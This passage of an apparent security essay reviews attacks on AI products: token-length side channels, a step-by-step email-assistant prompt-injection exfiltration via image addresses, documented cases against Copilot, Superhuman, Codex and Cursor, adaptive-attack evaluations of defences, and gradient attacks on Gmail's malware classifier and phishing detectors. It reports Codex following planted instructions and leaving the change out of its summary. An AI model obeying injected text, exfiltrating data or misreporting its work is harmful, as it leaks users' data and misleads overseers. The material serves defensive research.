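where mᵢ is the length of message i. If each word is one token, "I have an itchy rash" gives the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting the space before each word after the first. A great many sentences fit any such sequence. Even "She has a ... and a ...", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has nearly 800,000 solutions.

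Weiss and colleagues trained one language model to guess a reply's opening sentence from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence using the previous guess as context. They accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Eleven of the 16 services they examined leaked token lengths, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that this attack "did not exploit any weakness in the underlying AI model". That is true of the leak, but the model's predictable phrasing made the leak much easier to exploit. Chatbots often open with stock phrases, and Weiss and colleagues had trained their guessing models on GPT-4's replies. When they trained on general web text instead, their success rate on opening sentences fell from 54.5% to 5%. Although the fault was ordinary, the attack was not simple, because it required intercepted traffic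 and two specially trained models.

A provider can address this leak by adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in groups, or waiting to send the whole reply at once. Padding uses bandwidth, and the other options make the product feel slower. The internet company Cloudflare added padding after the 2024 study, but the problem remained. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise only the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of its encrypted messages. They tested 28 models with questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed in with thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the models, they project that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms, even if other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. The projection extends results from a much smaller sample, so real traffic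 might be harder to sort.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adopting padding. On one model hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. Sending tokens in groups of five and adding fake messages had similarly small effects on another hard-to-protect model, though grouping worked far better on most others. McDonald and Bar Or still think padding has probably removed the practical risk from current techniques.

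### An attack on the email assistant, step by step

The outsider from the first section wants the company's profit forecast. Suppose the company's document permissions are correct, so the employee is allowed to see the forecast. The attack could go as follows.

1. **The message enters.** The outsider sends an email that looks like a note about the forecast. It asks that any answer on the subject include an image, with the main figures added to the end of the image's address. The product stores it with the rest of the mailbox.
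2. **The search retrieves it.** A few days later the employee asks the assistant for the forecast. The search finds the real document and the outsider's email, since both concern the same subject, and conventional code pastes both into the prompt.
3. **The model follows it.** The model answers the question correctly and adds the image, with the figures in its address.
4. **The interface leaks the data.** The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the figures arrive in the log of the outsider's server. The employee sees a good answer and perhaps a broken picture.

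The company could try to stop the attack at several points, but only some of the repairs still work if the model is fooled.

| Where the attack could stop | Kind of weakness | Repair | Result if the model is still fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email shares a prompt with internal documents | Software design | Search outside email separately, with no access to internal documents | The model has no forecast to leak |
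| Model follows the email | AI weakness | Filter emails, or train the model to ignore instructions in them | The forecast leaks |
| Browser loads the image | Conventional bug | Load no images from addresses that the model has written | The forecast stays on the employee's screen |

The image rule is the least disruptive single fix that breaks this chain. The model still follows the outsider's instructions and writes the address, but nothing requests it. The employee loses only an occasional picture, whereas separating outside email would stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's message with the company's own budget.

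Developers have often chosen a weaker version of the rule, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a list of approved servers through a Microsoft Teams address. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and by January 2025 Aim Security had built EchoLeak, which needed no click.

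The same kind of leak then appeared in other companies' products. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security company PromptArmor in January 2026, describes an email assistant that also loaded images only from approved servers. One of these was Google's document server, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can record an answer when a browser opens a specially written address, so the stolen emails went into a form that the attacker controlled. The user had only asked for a summary of recent email. PromptArmor extracted parts of more than 40 emails in a single response. In a 2026 note with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison identified the rule that allowed images from Google's server as the root cause. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday.

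A few months later, PromptArmor used a Google Form in the same way against an OpenAI agent, as it describes in *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. A list of approved servers is safe only if no server on it will store or forward data for a stranger. Few developers can be sure of that for a large site, so it is safer to load no outside images.

Even a strict image rule blocks only one way for data to leak. Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make it put private emails into the address of a page it requested. The request came from the assistant's own web tool, so an image rule would not have stopped it. The example assistant can send email and run programs, and each of those tools needs its own limit.

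### Whether the problems are the same

Harang summed up the 2024 talk with the line "The problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new". One way to test this claim is to imagine each product without its model and ask whether the fault would remain.

Without the AI model, the FFmpeg flaw and the wrong document permissions would remain, although fewer people would come across the exposed files. The token-length leak would disappear because there would be no stream of tokens, but that type of fault is older. Weiss and colleagues cite work from 2019 that recovered search queries from encrypted traffic, which was possible because search engines sent a message for every letter the user typed.

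Old versions of LangChain, a popular library for building products on language models, had two other familiar flaws. One plugin allowed SQL injection because it turned a user's question into a database command and ran it. Another was open to server-side request forgery. Harang recommended the usual fixes of letting the model fill in only specific values and giving each plugin as few permissions as possible.

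The claim fits the other faults less well. Loading an image in the email assistant would be harmless if the address could be chosen only by the company's programmers. Running short programs would be much less dangerous if they were written only by trusted staff. But the model lets a stranger's text determine what the trusted parts of the product do. This gives outsiders a new way to reach old bugs, so a fault that was once minor can become serious.

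The weakness in the model itself may also be harder to repair than older ones such as SQL injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such repair may ever exist for language models, because they make no internal distinction between instructions and data. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

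NVIDIA has itself compared attacks on models to SQL injection, arguing that the fault lies with the application. Both sides give much the same practical advice, which is to limit the product's actions with ordinary code that a prompt can't change. David C worries that experienced web developers will hear "injection" and expect a complete fix. Harang's line is good advice on where to look for repairs, but it makes the entry point seem more familiar than it is.

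### Coding agents

Coding agents write, run and test programs on a developer's computer, often with all of the developer's permissions. Lynch and Harang (2025) warned in *From Prompts to Pwns* that attackers may be able to control the model behind any agent, and that developers should be very careful about which tools it can use.

For NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, published in October 2025, the red team set up a fake software library and posed as an outside contributor. The testers filed a bug report with instructions to run a command that secretly downloaded malicious code. A demonstration agent from Anthropic, released with a warning about prompt injection, ran the command when a user asked for help with open bug reports. The code editor Cursor recognised the danger and refused. So the testers hid the download in the installation script of a harmless-looking package and proposed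 adding it to the library. When a user asked Cursor to review the proposal, Cursor installed the package for testing, which gave the testers control of the computer. The attack depended on the user having let Cursor run commands automatically.

Malicious packages are an old problem, and a hurried human reviewer might have installed this one too. With the agent, a routine request for a review was enough to get it installed, and nobody had to look at the package. Cursor's refusal shows that defences in the model and its prompts can stop a crude attempt, but they didn't stop one that was slightly better disguised.

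A chart-drawing assistant can often do without free-form code, but a coding agent has to run such code, so it needs a different repair. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, calls for three mandatory limits: the agent can connect only to approved places on the network, can't write files outside its project, and can never change its own configuration files, some of which contain commands that run automatically outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits, because an approved program can start another program that bypasses the agent's own checks. It also warns that people who must approve every action tend to stop reading the requests.

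NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a later case, in which a malicious package rewrote the file of project instructions read by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The developer had asked Codex to change a greeting, but it followed the planted instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program instead. Its summary of the work didn't mention the delay. OpenAI decided that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk, because a malicious package can already run its own code, and made no changes. NVIDIA called that a fair assessment. The package could have edited the program directly, but working through Codex let the delay pass as the change the developer had requested.

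By July 2026, the red team's list of common faults in agents had grown to four: no limits on who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound connections, and passwords or keys that the agent could read. Some agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone on the company's internal network. All four faults are conventional, but exposed passwords can result from following good advice. Programmers have long put passwords in environment variables, which are settings held in memory, to avoid writing them to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the programmers' own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print the settings.

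Blocking outbound connections slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. It didn't always protect the passwords, because the testers could often get an agent to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping permanent credentials out of the agent's reach and giving it a short-lived credential with narrow permissions only when a task requires one.

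## The opposing view: defences must face the strongest attack

Keeping credentials away from an agent protects them even if the model is easy to fool. Many developers also rely on defences meant to stop attackers from fooling the model at all, such as extra training, warnings in the prompt, or a second model that screens inputs. Other researchers, many of them at the same companies as the red teams, argue that a test of such a defence means little unless the testers have tried as hard as they can to break it. Their argument is about how to know whether a defence works, so it doesn't depend on what most attackers do.

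### The worst-case argument

A defence is only as good as its performance against the best attack. If a filter stops 99 kinds of malicious email but lets through the hundredth, an attacker who finds that kind can keep using it and can publish it for people with no skill. Counting the most common attacks is a poor way to measure this danger, because attackers choose their methods partly in response to the defences they meet.

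Attackers also adapt. A developer has to release a defence first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like, which is why Nasr and colleagues called their paper *The Attacker Moves Second*. A test that uses only old attacks doesn't account for this adaptation, so a weak defence can pass it easily, especially if its developers trained it on similar examples. Even a good test can't prove that a defence is secure, and a failure to break the defence is informative only if the testers made a serious attempt.

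Cryptographers have reasoned like this since the 19th century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak through former employees, stolen equipment and experiment, and a company can replace a key more quickly and easily than a design. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives the attacker the full design and checks whether the secret key alone keeps the system secure.

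Nasr and colleagues apply the principle to language models by assuming an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with a good cipher, but not if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. This standard is hard for language models to meet because most of their defences have nothing that corresponds to a key.

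### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published tests of 12 defences. Three used special wording in the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four screened text with a separate classifier, and two relied on a check that was supposed to be secret from attackers.

The team's four families of attack (gradient-based, reinforcement learning, search and human) all follow the same loop: propose candidates, score them, keep the best, and use the results to propose more. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries at the target. The human attacks came from an online contest.

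For each defence, the team picked the attacks it thought most likely to work. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The table gives some results for the search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

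| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text in the prompt as untrusted) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (separate classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret second run of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

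The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest example of how a weak test misleads. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so every defence added to it got a perfect score. No defence on GPT-5 Mini failed as often as 90% of the time, which qualifies the headline figure, though Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised those rates. PIGuard did comparatively well, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

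The test of MELON comes closest to following Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. On the open model Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model was given no information about this check. The rate rose to 95% when the attacking model had the details of MELON's design, so keeping the design secret had given some protection.

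Later work has found the same pattern, though sometimes a weaker one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for a range of defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a small Llama model the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. In those tests, using only fixed attacks would have understated the danger but still revealed it.

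Nasr and colleagues left out one important kind of defence, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material, so a planted instruction can't add a step. They skipped it because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such agents can handle only a limited set of tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups, and its adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only set-up that held used ordinary code to check the model's replies, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly which secrets must not get out. Still, the researchers who test hardest now give much the same advice as NVIDIA's red team, which is to put the important limits in code that a prompt can't change.

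### What the human contest cost

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Human attackers and the search attack were both tried on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

The 100% figure for handcrafted prompts combines the results of all the participants as if they were a single attacker, so it doesn't show that handcrafted prompts are better than search. Hundreds of people might work on one scenario, whereas the search attack was run once on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than search, and the other two did worse than search.

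An attack by hundreds of people is not low-cost, even if each of them needs only a keyboard. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A successful prompt takes almost no effort to copy, but it may not work on other models. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models.

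By comparison, the search attack was quick. Where it succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The successful attacks were mostly readable text, and a person could have written many of them. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies.

However, the search attack got far more feedback than a real outsider might. After each try, it received the target's output and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. An attacker who emails another company's assistant sees neither. If the same assistant is on sale, they could practise on their own copy, but it would hold different documents and might have different settings.

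### Automated attackers since 2025

Nasr and colleagues wrote that people were often better attackers than machines "at this moment in time", but OpenAI has since reported the opposite result on one set of tasks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It practised against a varied group of models that were learning to defend themselves at the same time, so its old attacks gradually stopped working and it had to find new ones. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

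On scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The message that worked included false details suggesting that it came from an administrator. NVIDIA's testers had used much the same trick by hand, so a very expensive search can still produce a simple attack.

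Strong attacks can also be used to train models to resist attack. Research on image recognition had shown that training a model on a fixed set of weak attacks gives little protection, while training it on attacks recomputed at each stage gives much more. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model, and the contestants' recorded attacks all failed. GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest material that OpenAI had kept out of its training, resisting between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

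A good score still depends on who is attacking. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which 16 AI agents worked together on prompt injections, with at most 320 tries per scenario. In each of the 100 simulated scenarios, the attacker wanted a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't pass simply by recognising that the action was dangerous.

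A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only weaker attackers would have reported a perfect defence. It resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries when the attacking agents ran on older Gemini Flash models. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, the model resisted in 87% of scenarios over 150 tries and in 66% over the full 320. Three leading open models each resisted in only 1%.

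These figures are for the models alone, because the researchers had switched off Google's other protections. In a separate test with those protections on, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their attack succeeded in six scenarios within 25 tries, while the best attack they could obtain from earlier work succeeded in two.

### Gradients and language models

None of these recent attackers used the target's gradients. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on just one of the 12 defences they tested, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They make one of the strongest arguments for hard testing, but they also call gradient methods for language models unreliable and largely agree with Microsoft's red team on that point. The two sides differ more over whether a defence that stops simple attacks has passed a meaningful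 test.

A direct comparison supports the low opinion of gradient-based attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG, which uses gradients, with TAP, a search method that extends PAIR. They used each to build injections meant to work across many tasks. Against a small Qwen model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. A GCG run took nearly 22 hours, and a TAP run took about two and a half.

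The team then replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones. On the two groups of tasks they tried, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the original about 25%, so the gradient appeared to add nothing. However, TAP had an advantage because GPT-5 wrote its candidates. The experiment therefore partly compares access to a target's weights with access to a much stronger model, and most attackers would find the stronger model easier to get.

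The attacks also transferred poorly to other models. When Hofer and colleagues reused injections that GCG had computed successfully on the small Qwen model, the injections worked between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result on a model from another family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

But white-box attacks are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them write better ones. The best new algorithm made Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, produce a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Against an open model from OpenAI that screens text for safety, the new algorithms raised the success rate from just under 50% to 80%. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated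 attack research as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

Even here, gradients may not have been necessary. Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the Meta-SecAlign defence 96% of the time with a search-based attack, though on a different task.

### The malware detector in Gmail

The best counterexample to the red teams' view involves a different sort of AI product, the system that checks Gmail attachments. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used gradients to attack it in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

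Scanning every attachment with every tool would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a small neural network, does part of this routing. It reads only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

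Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones, so the researchers had full white-box access to part of a major commercial product. Microsoft's team says attackers usually lack such access. Magika's developers had never claimed it could withstand attacks, and had invited others to look for adversarial examples.

The researchers adapted GCG to choose which bytes of a file to change, and allowed only changes that kept the file working. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

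The 90% rate is for Magika alone, and Gmail has other checks. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through the real service to their own account, and it arrived. This was a single red-team demonstration under favourable conditions. The researchers also had to get past several conventional checks, and the altered file might not open normally on every recipient's computer. They note that very few cases are known of real attackers using gradients against a working product.

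They then worked with Google on a repair. Simply retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret helped at first. An attacker who used one substitute model to work out a 10-byte change succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the weights were public. But attackers could regain most of their earlier success rate by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

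Training Magika on altered files had a different drawback. Protection against 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and protection against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Even a small drop affects many people in a service as large as Gmail.

The defence scrambles each file's bytes with one round of a standard cipher, using a secret key, before Magika reads them. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 substitutes and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the defence into Gmail. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping the key secret while making the method public. An attacker who obtained the key and the new weights could probably still succeed.

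Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues judge this repair by a more forgiving standard than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although Nasr and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers. They aimed to make attacks difficult enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, even if some would still work. The two standards are compatible. Testing with a strong attack gives operators a realistic estimate of the effort needed to break a defence, which testing with a weak attack would greatly overestimate, and they can then decide whether that effort is high enough.

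### Why gradients suit classifiers

Image classifiers have similar problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that recognise a company's logo in a picture of a web page and check whether the page belongs to that company. Earlier papers had reported attack success rates of about 0% against these detectors. Roh and colleagues used gradient-based attacks adapted to the defence, which succeeded 84% to 96% of the time against the three main components.

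Roh and colleagues found three faults in the earlier work. Some tests used weak attacks, and in one case the testers had programmed the attack incorrectly. Several detectors rounded off numbers inside the network, which made the gradients hard to compute but did little to stop an attacker who knew about the rounding. Most of the tests covered individual neural networks rather than the whole detector. When Roh and colleagues attacked one complete detector with 5,000 phishing pages, the share it caught fell from 76% to 3%. The attackers in that test had full knowledge of the component that finds logos and other objects on the page.

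Gradients work much better on these systems partly because the attacker's goal is simpler. A classifier gives one answer from a fixed list, and often any wrong answer will do, so the error used to compute the gradient is very close to what the attacker wants to change. An attacker targeting an agent may need it to call a particular tool with the right details. Hofer and colleagues found that aiming GCG directly at the tool call worked badly, so they aimed for a sentence in which the model agreed to act. However, a model can write that sentence and then fail to do the task.

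Files and images also leave more room for changes than text does. A byte can't change as slightly as a pixel, but many common file formats can hold a thousand or more bytes that don't affect how the file works and that nobody reads. Text in an email, however, has to get past filters that look for gibberish, and perhaps past a suspicious employee.

The attacker also usually controls the classifier's whole input, since a file reaches Magika more or less as the sender made it. But a language model receives an injected email alongside the developer's instructions, the user's question and other documents, most of which the attacker has never seen, so a string of tokens computed for one prompt may do nothing in another.

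Attackers can also develop their attacks on substitutes for Magika. It is small enough for a determined attacker to train hundreds of similar models on similar data, and changes to a file that fool all of them have a good chance of fooling Magika too. Hardly anyone could afford to train even one substitute for GPT-5, so its attackers have to use an open model that may be very different from it.

Finally, an attacker can persuade a language model in plain English, which doesn't work on a file-type classifier like Magika. Someone who attacks a chat product by hand can invent a plausible story and improve it after each reply. To attack Magika by hand, they would have to guess which bytes matter, whereas a gradient lets them calculate it. Images fall somewhere in between, because a person can see a logo and try changing it. Roh and colleagues also tested an attack that covers part of the logo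 with a white patch, since they expected practical attackers to prefer a method that needs no knowledge of the detector.

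## What studies of real attackers have found

Web pages made by criminals can be used to check whether practical attackers work as Roh and colleagues expected, since nobody hired those attackers or told them which methods to use. The best-known attempt is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the study of phishing pages that Microsoft's red team cites. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022 where, according to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

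The paper makes a weaker claim than its title does. It argues that there is little evidence of gradient-based attacks outside the laboratory, which is much easier to establish than that such attacks don't happen.

### Reported incidents

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They say they found no evidence of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

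A keyword search is a weak test, though. A journalist writing about a scam that got past a filter has little reason to use either phrase, and the victim may never learn how the attacker did it. Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones but had only 32 AI security incidents. They found that published accounts leave out too much about the company and its AI to study attackers' motives thoroughly. An attacker's exact method is probably at least as hard to determine from them.

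*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that watch network traffic for intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past one. It also calls such attacks impractical, partly because these systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. But an intrusion that succeeded this way would raise no alarm, so a few could have happened without being recorded.

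### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The study's main evidence comes from a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks including matching logos, comparing whole pages and finding input forms. It scores how likely each page is to be phishing, and human analysts check pages with uncertain scores. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, which accounted for 9,174 of the uncertain results.

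Two of the researchers independently judged from the screenshots whether each page could be an adversarial example, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped after finding 100 possible examples among about 4,600 pages. The rest had confused the detector only because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo. The researchers then looked for what had confused the detector in each of the 100 pages.

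| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms, or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. The most common tactics stop software from reading the company's name in an image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Some pages were even cruder, including six that had neither a logo nor a company name.

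Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably did not compute gradients to create these attacks. The attackers could observe little of the detector's behavior, which supports this conclusion. To learn whether the detector had caught a page, a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether its address appeared on a blocklist. Anyone can download all 100 screenshots from the *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website and check how the researchers classified them.

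### How much a page reveals about its maker

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excludes any page confidently classified as harmless. An attacker with access to gradients would normally keep adjusting a page until it reached that point, so the sample would miss the best gradient-based attacks but include clumsy attempts that half worked. However, few phishers could have computed gradients on the detector itself. The rest would have had to build their attack on a different model, and attacks that transfer badly might well end up in the sample. The apparent absence of such attacks is some evidence that gradient-based methods were not widely used.

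The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye. People can easily see a blurred or stretched logo, but a computed change to an image may be invisible in a screenshot, and a page altered this way would look like an ordinary copy of the real site. The researchers might have become suspicious because they saw no obvious reason for such a page to confuse the detector, or they might have missed it.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle how the attackers worked, because different methods can produce the same result. In their study of Gmail's malware detector, Nasr and colleagues consider the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. They describe an attacker who follows much the same procedure as GCG but picks the candidate changes at random, tests them and keeps the best. This attacker would also end up with a working file with a few changed bytes, and an investigator with only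 the file could hardly tell which method produced it.

The same problem affects the apparently handmade pages. A blurred logo looks the same in a screenshot whether the phisher blurred it by hand, used a program that tried hundreds of degrees of blur until one worked, or copied a poor image without ever thinking about detectors.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit most of this. They write that they can't be certain the attackers' methods had little in common with gradient-based ones, and that they could only be completely sure by asking the attacker. They end the paper by calling for better forensic methods, since "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" They repeat this caveat in their slides and poster. The pages are good evidence that simple tactics are common and can cause problems for a modern detector, but much weaker evidence that attackers use nothing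 else.

It is also unclear how much the tactics achieved. The paper reports that the attackers had "some degree of success", but a page with an uncertain score goes to an analyst, who may well block it. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, has an entry with the same counts of tactics. According to that entry, the pages evaded the model that compares appearances, but other components of the detector identified them.

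### A larger collection of phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied far more pages in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software could open 6.1 million of these. After removing error pages and thinning out near-duplicates, they had 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

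The researchers tested seven published detectors on these pages, giving each the same reference lists of brands to make the comparison fair. They tested one detector on only 4,190 pages because it relied on paid Google searches. The detectors' performance fell 20.7% compared with the tidier collections usually used in research. PhishZoo caught the most phishing pages, at 78%, but it raised false alarms on 93% of legitimate pages and identified the imitated brand only 13% of the time.

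Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 failures by hand and found three main ways phishers got past the detectors. Some pages exploited a weakness in a detector's sequence of steps, for example by leaving out the login form it looks for. Others had logos or screenshots that the model represented internally as very similar to legitimate ones. The rest relied on simple changes, such as removing the logo or changing its colour. One page imitating Facebook just wrote the name in capitals and a different font.

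This broadly agrees with the earlier study, and this time the researchers did examine pages that detectors had missed. But the second group could include computed attacks, because the category describes the effect on the model, not the attacker's method. A logo may resemble a legitimate one inside the model because the attacker calculated it or tried many versions, or by chance.

The phishers had also never faced these seven detectors as tested, because Ji and colleagues had retrained them. A page that beats one of them may have been designed to beat a different filter, or none. Some failures happened only because the brand had changed its logo or layout and the detector's reference list was out of date. Some of what researchers call "evasion" is therefore the detector's own error.

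Any rare attacks would probably be missing from the data. To remove unusable pages, Ji and colleagues grouped similar screenshots and kept only groups of more than 20. This was a sensible way to clean up 6.1 million screenshots, and it kept over 90% of them. But if an attacker computed a handful of pages to target a few people, those pages might never have been reported, or the filter might have removed them. The collection is therefore much better evidence about mass phishing than about targeted attacks.

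Ji and colleagues also made their own changes to logos, using data from 110 popular websites. They made some visible changes, such as a new colour or position, and computed others with full access to a model. Both kinds seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos, and changes computed against one model also worked against others. Phishers who used gradients could therefore expect some success against such detectors, so if few do, the reason isn't that the method fails.

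### Whether the pages fool people

A phishing page that evades a detector still fails if visitors find it suspicious. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how users perceive pages altered to evade detection. Ji and colleagues cite the results as showing that these pages threaten both people and detectors. Some pages that got past a real detector have fooled most viewers, even IT experts, while others are easy to recognise.

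The alterations don't have to be subtle. *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* (2024) presents a set of attacks on logos that exploit how people can overlook large visual changes if the logo keeps its meaning. Gradients are very useful for finding changes too small to see, which much research on adversarial images assumes are necessary. A phisher who can redraw a logo in another typeface without alarming anyone has less need for gradients.

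### Spam on Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook dealt with spam. For example, a spammer trying to post a pornographic image with a link had to get past four layers of defence.

1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a program is carrying out the action. This also stops attackers from sending the system thousands of test images in a short time.
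2. **Access.** It checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the user obtained permission to post legitimately.
3. **Activity.** It looks for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's, such as posting too fast or contacting people in an unusual pattern.
4. **Application.** It examines the content itself. Facebook's image classifiers, the usual target in research papers, mostly do their work here.

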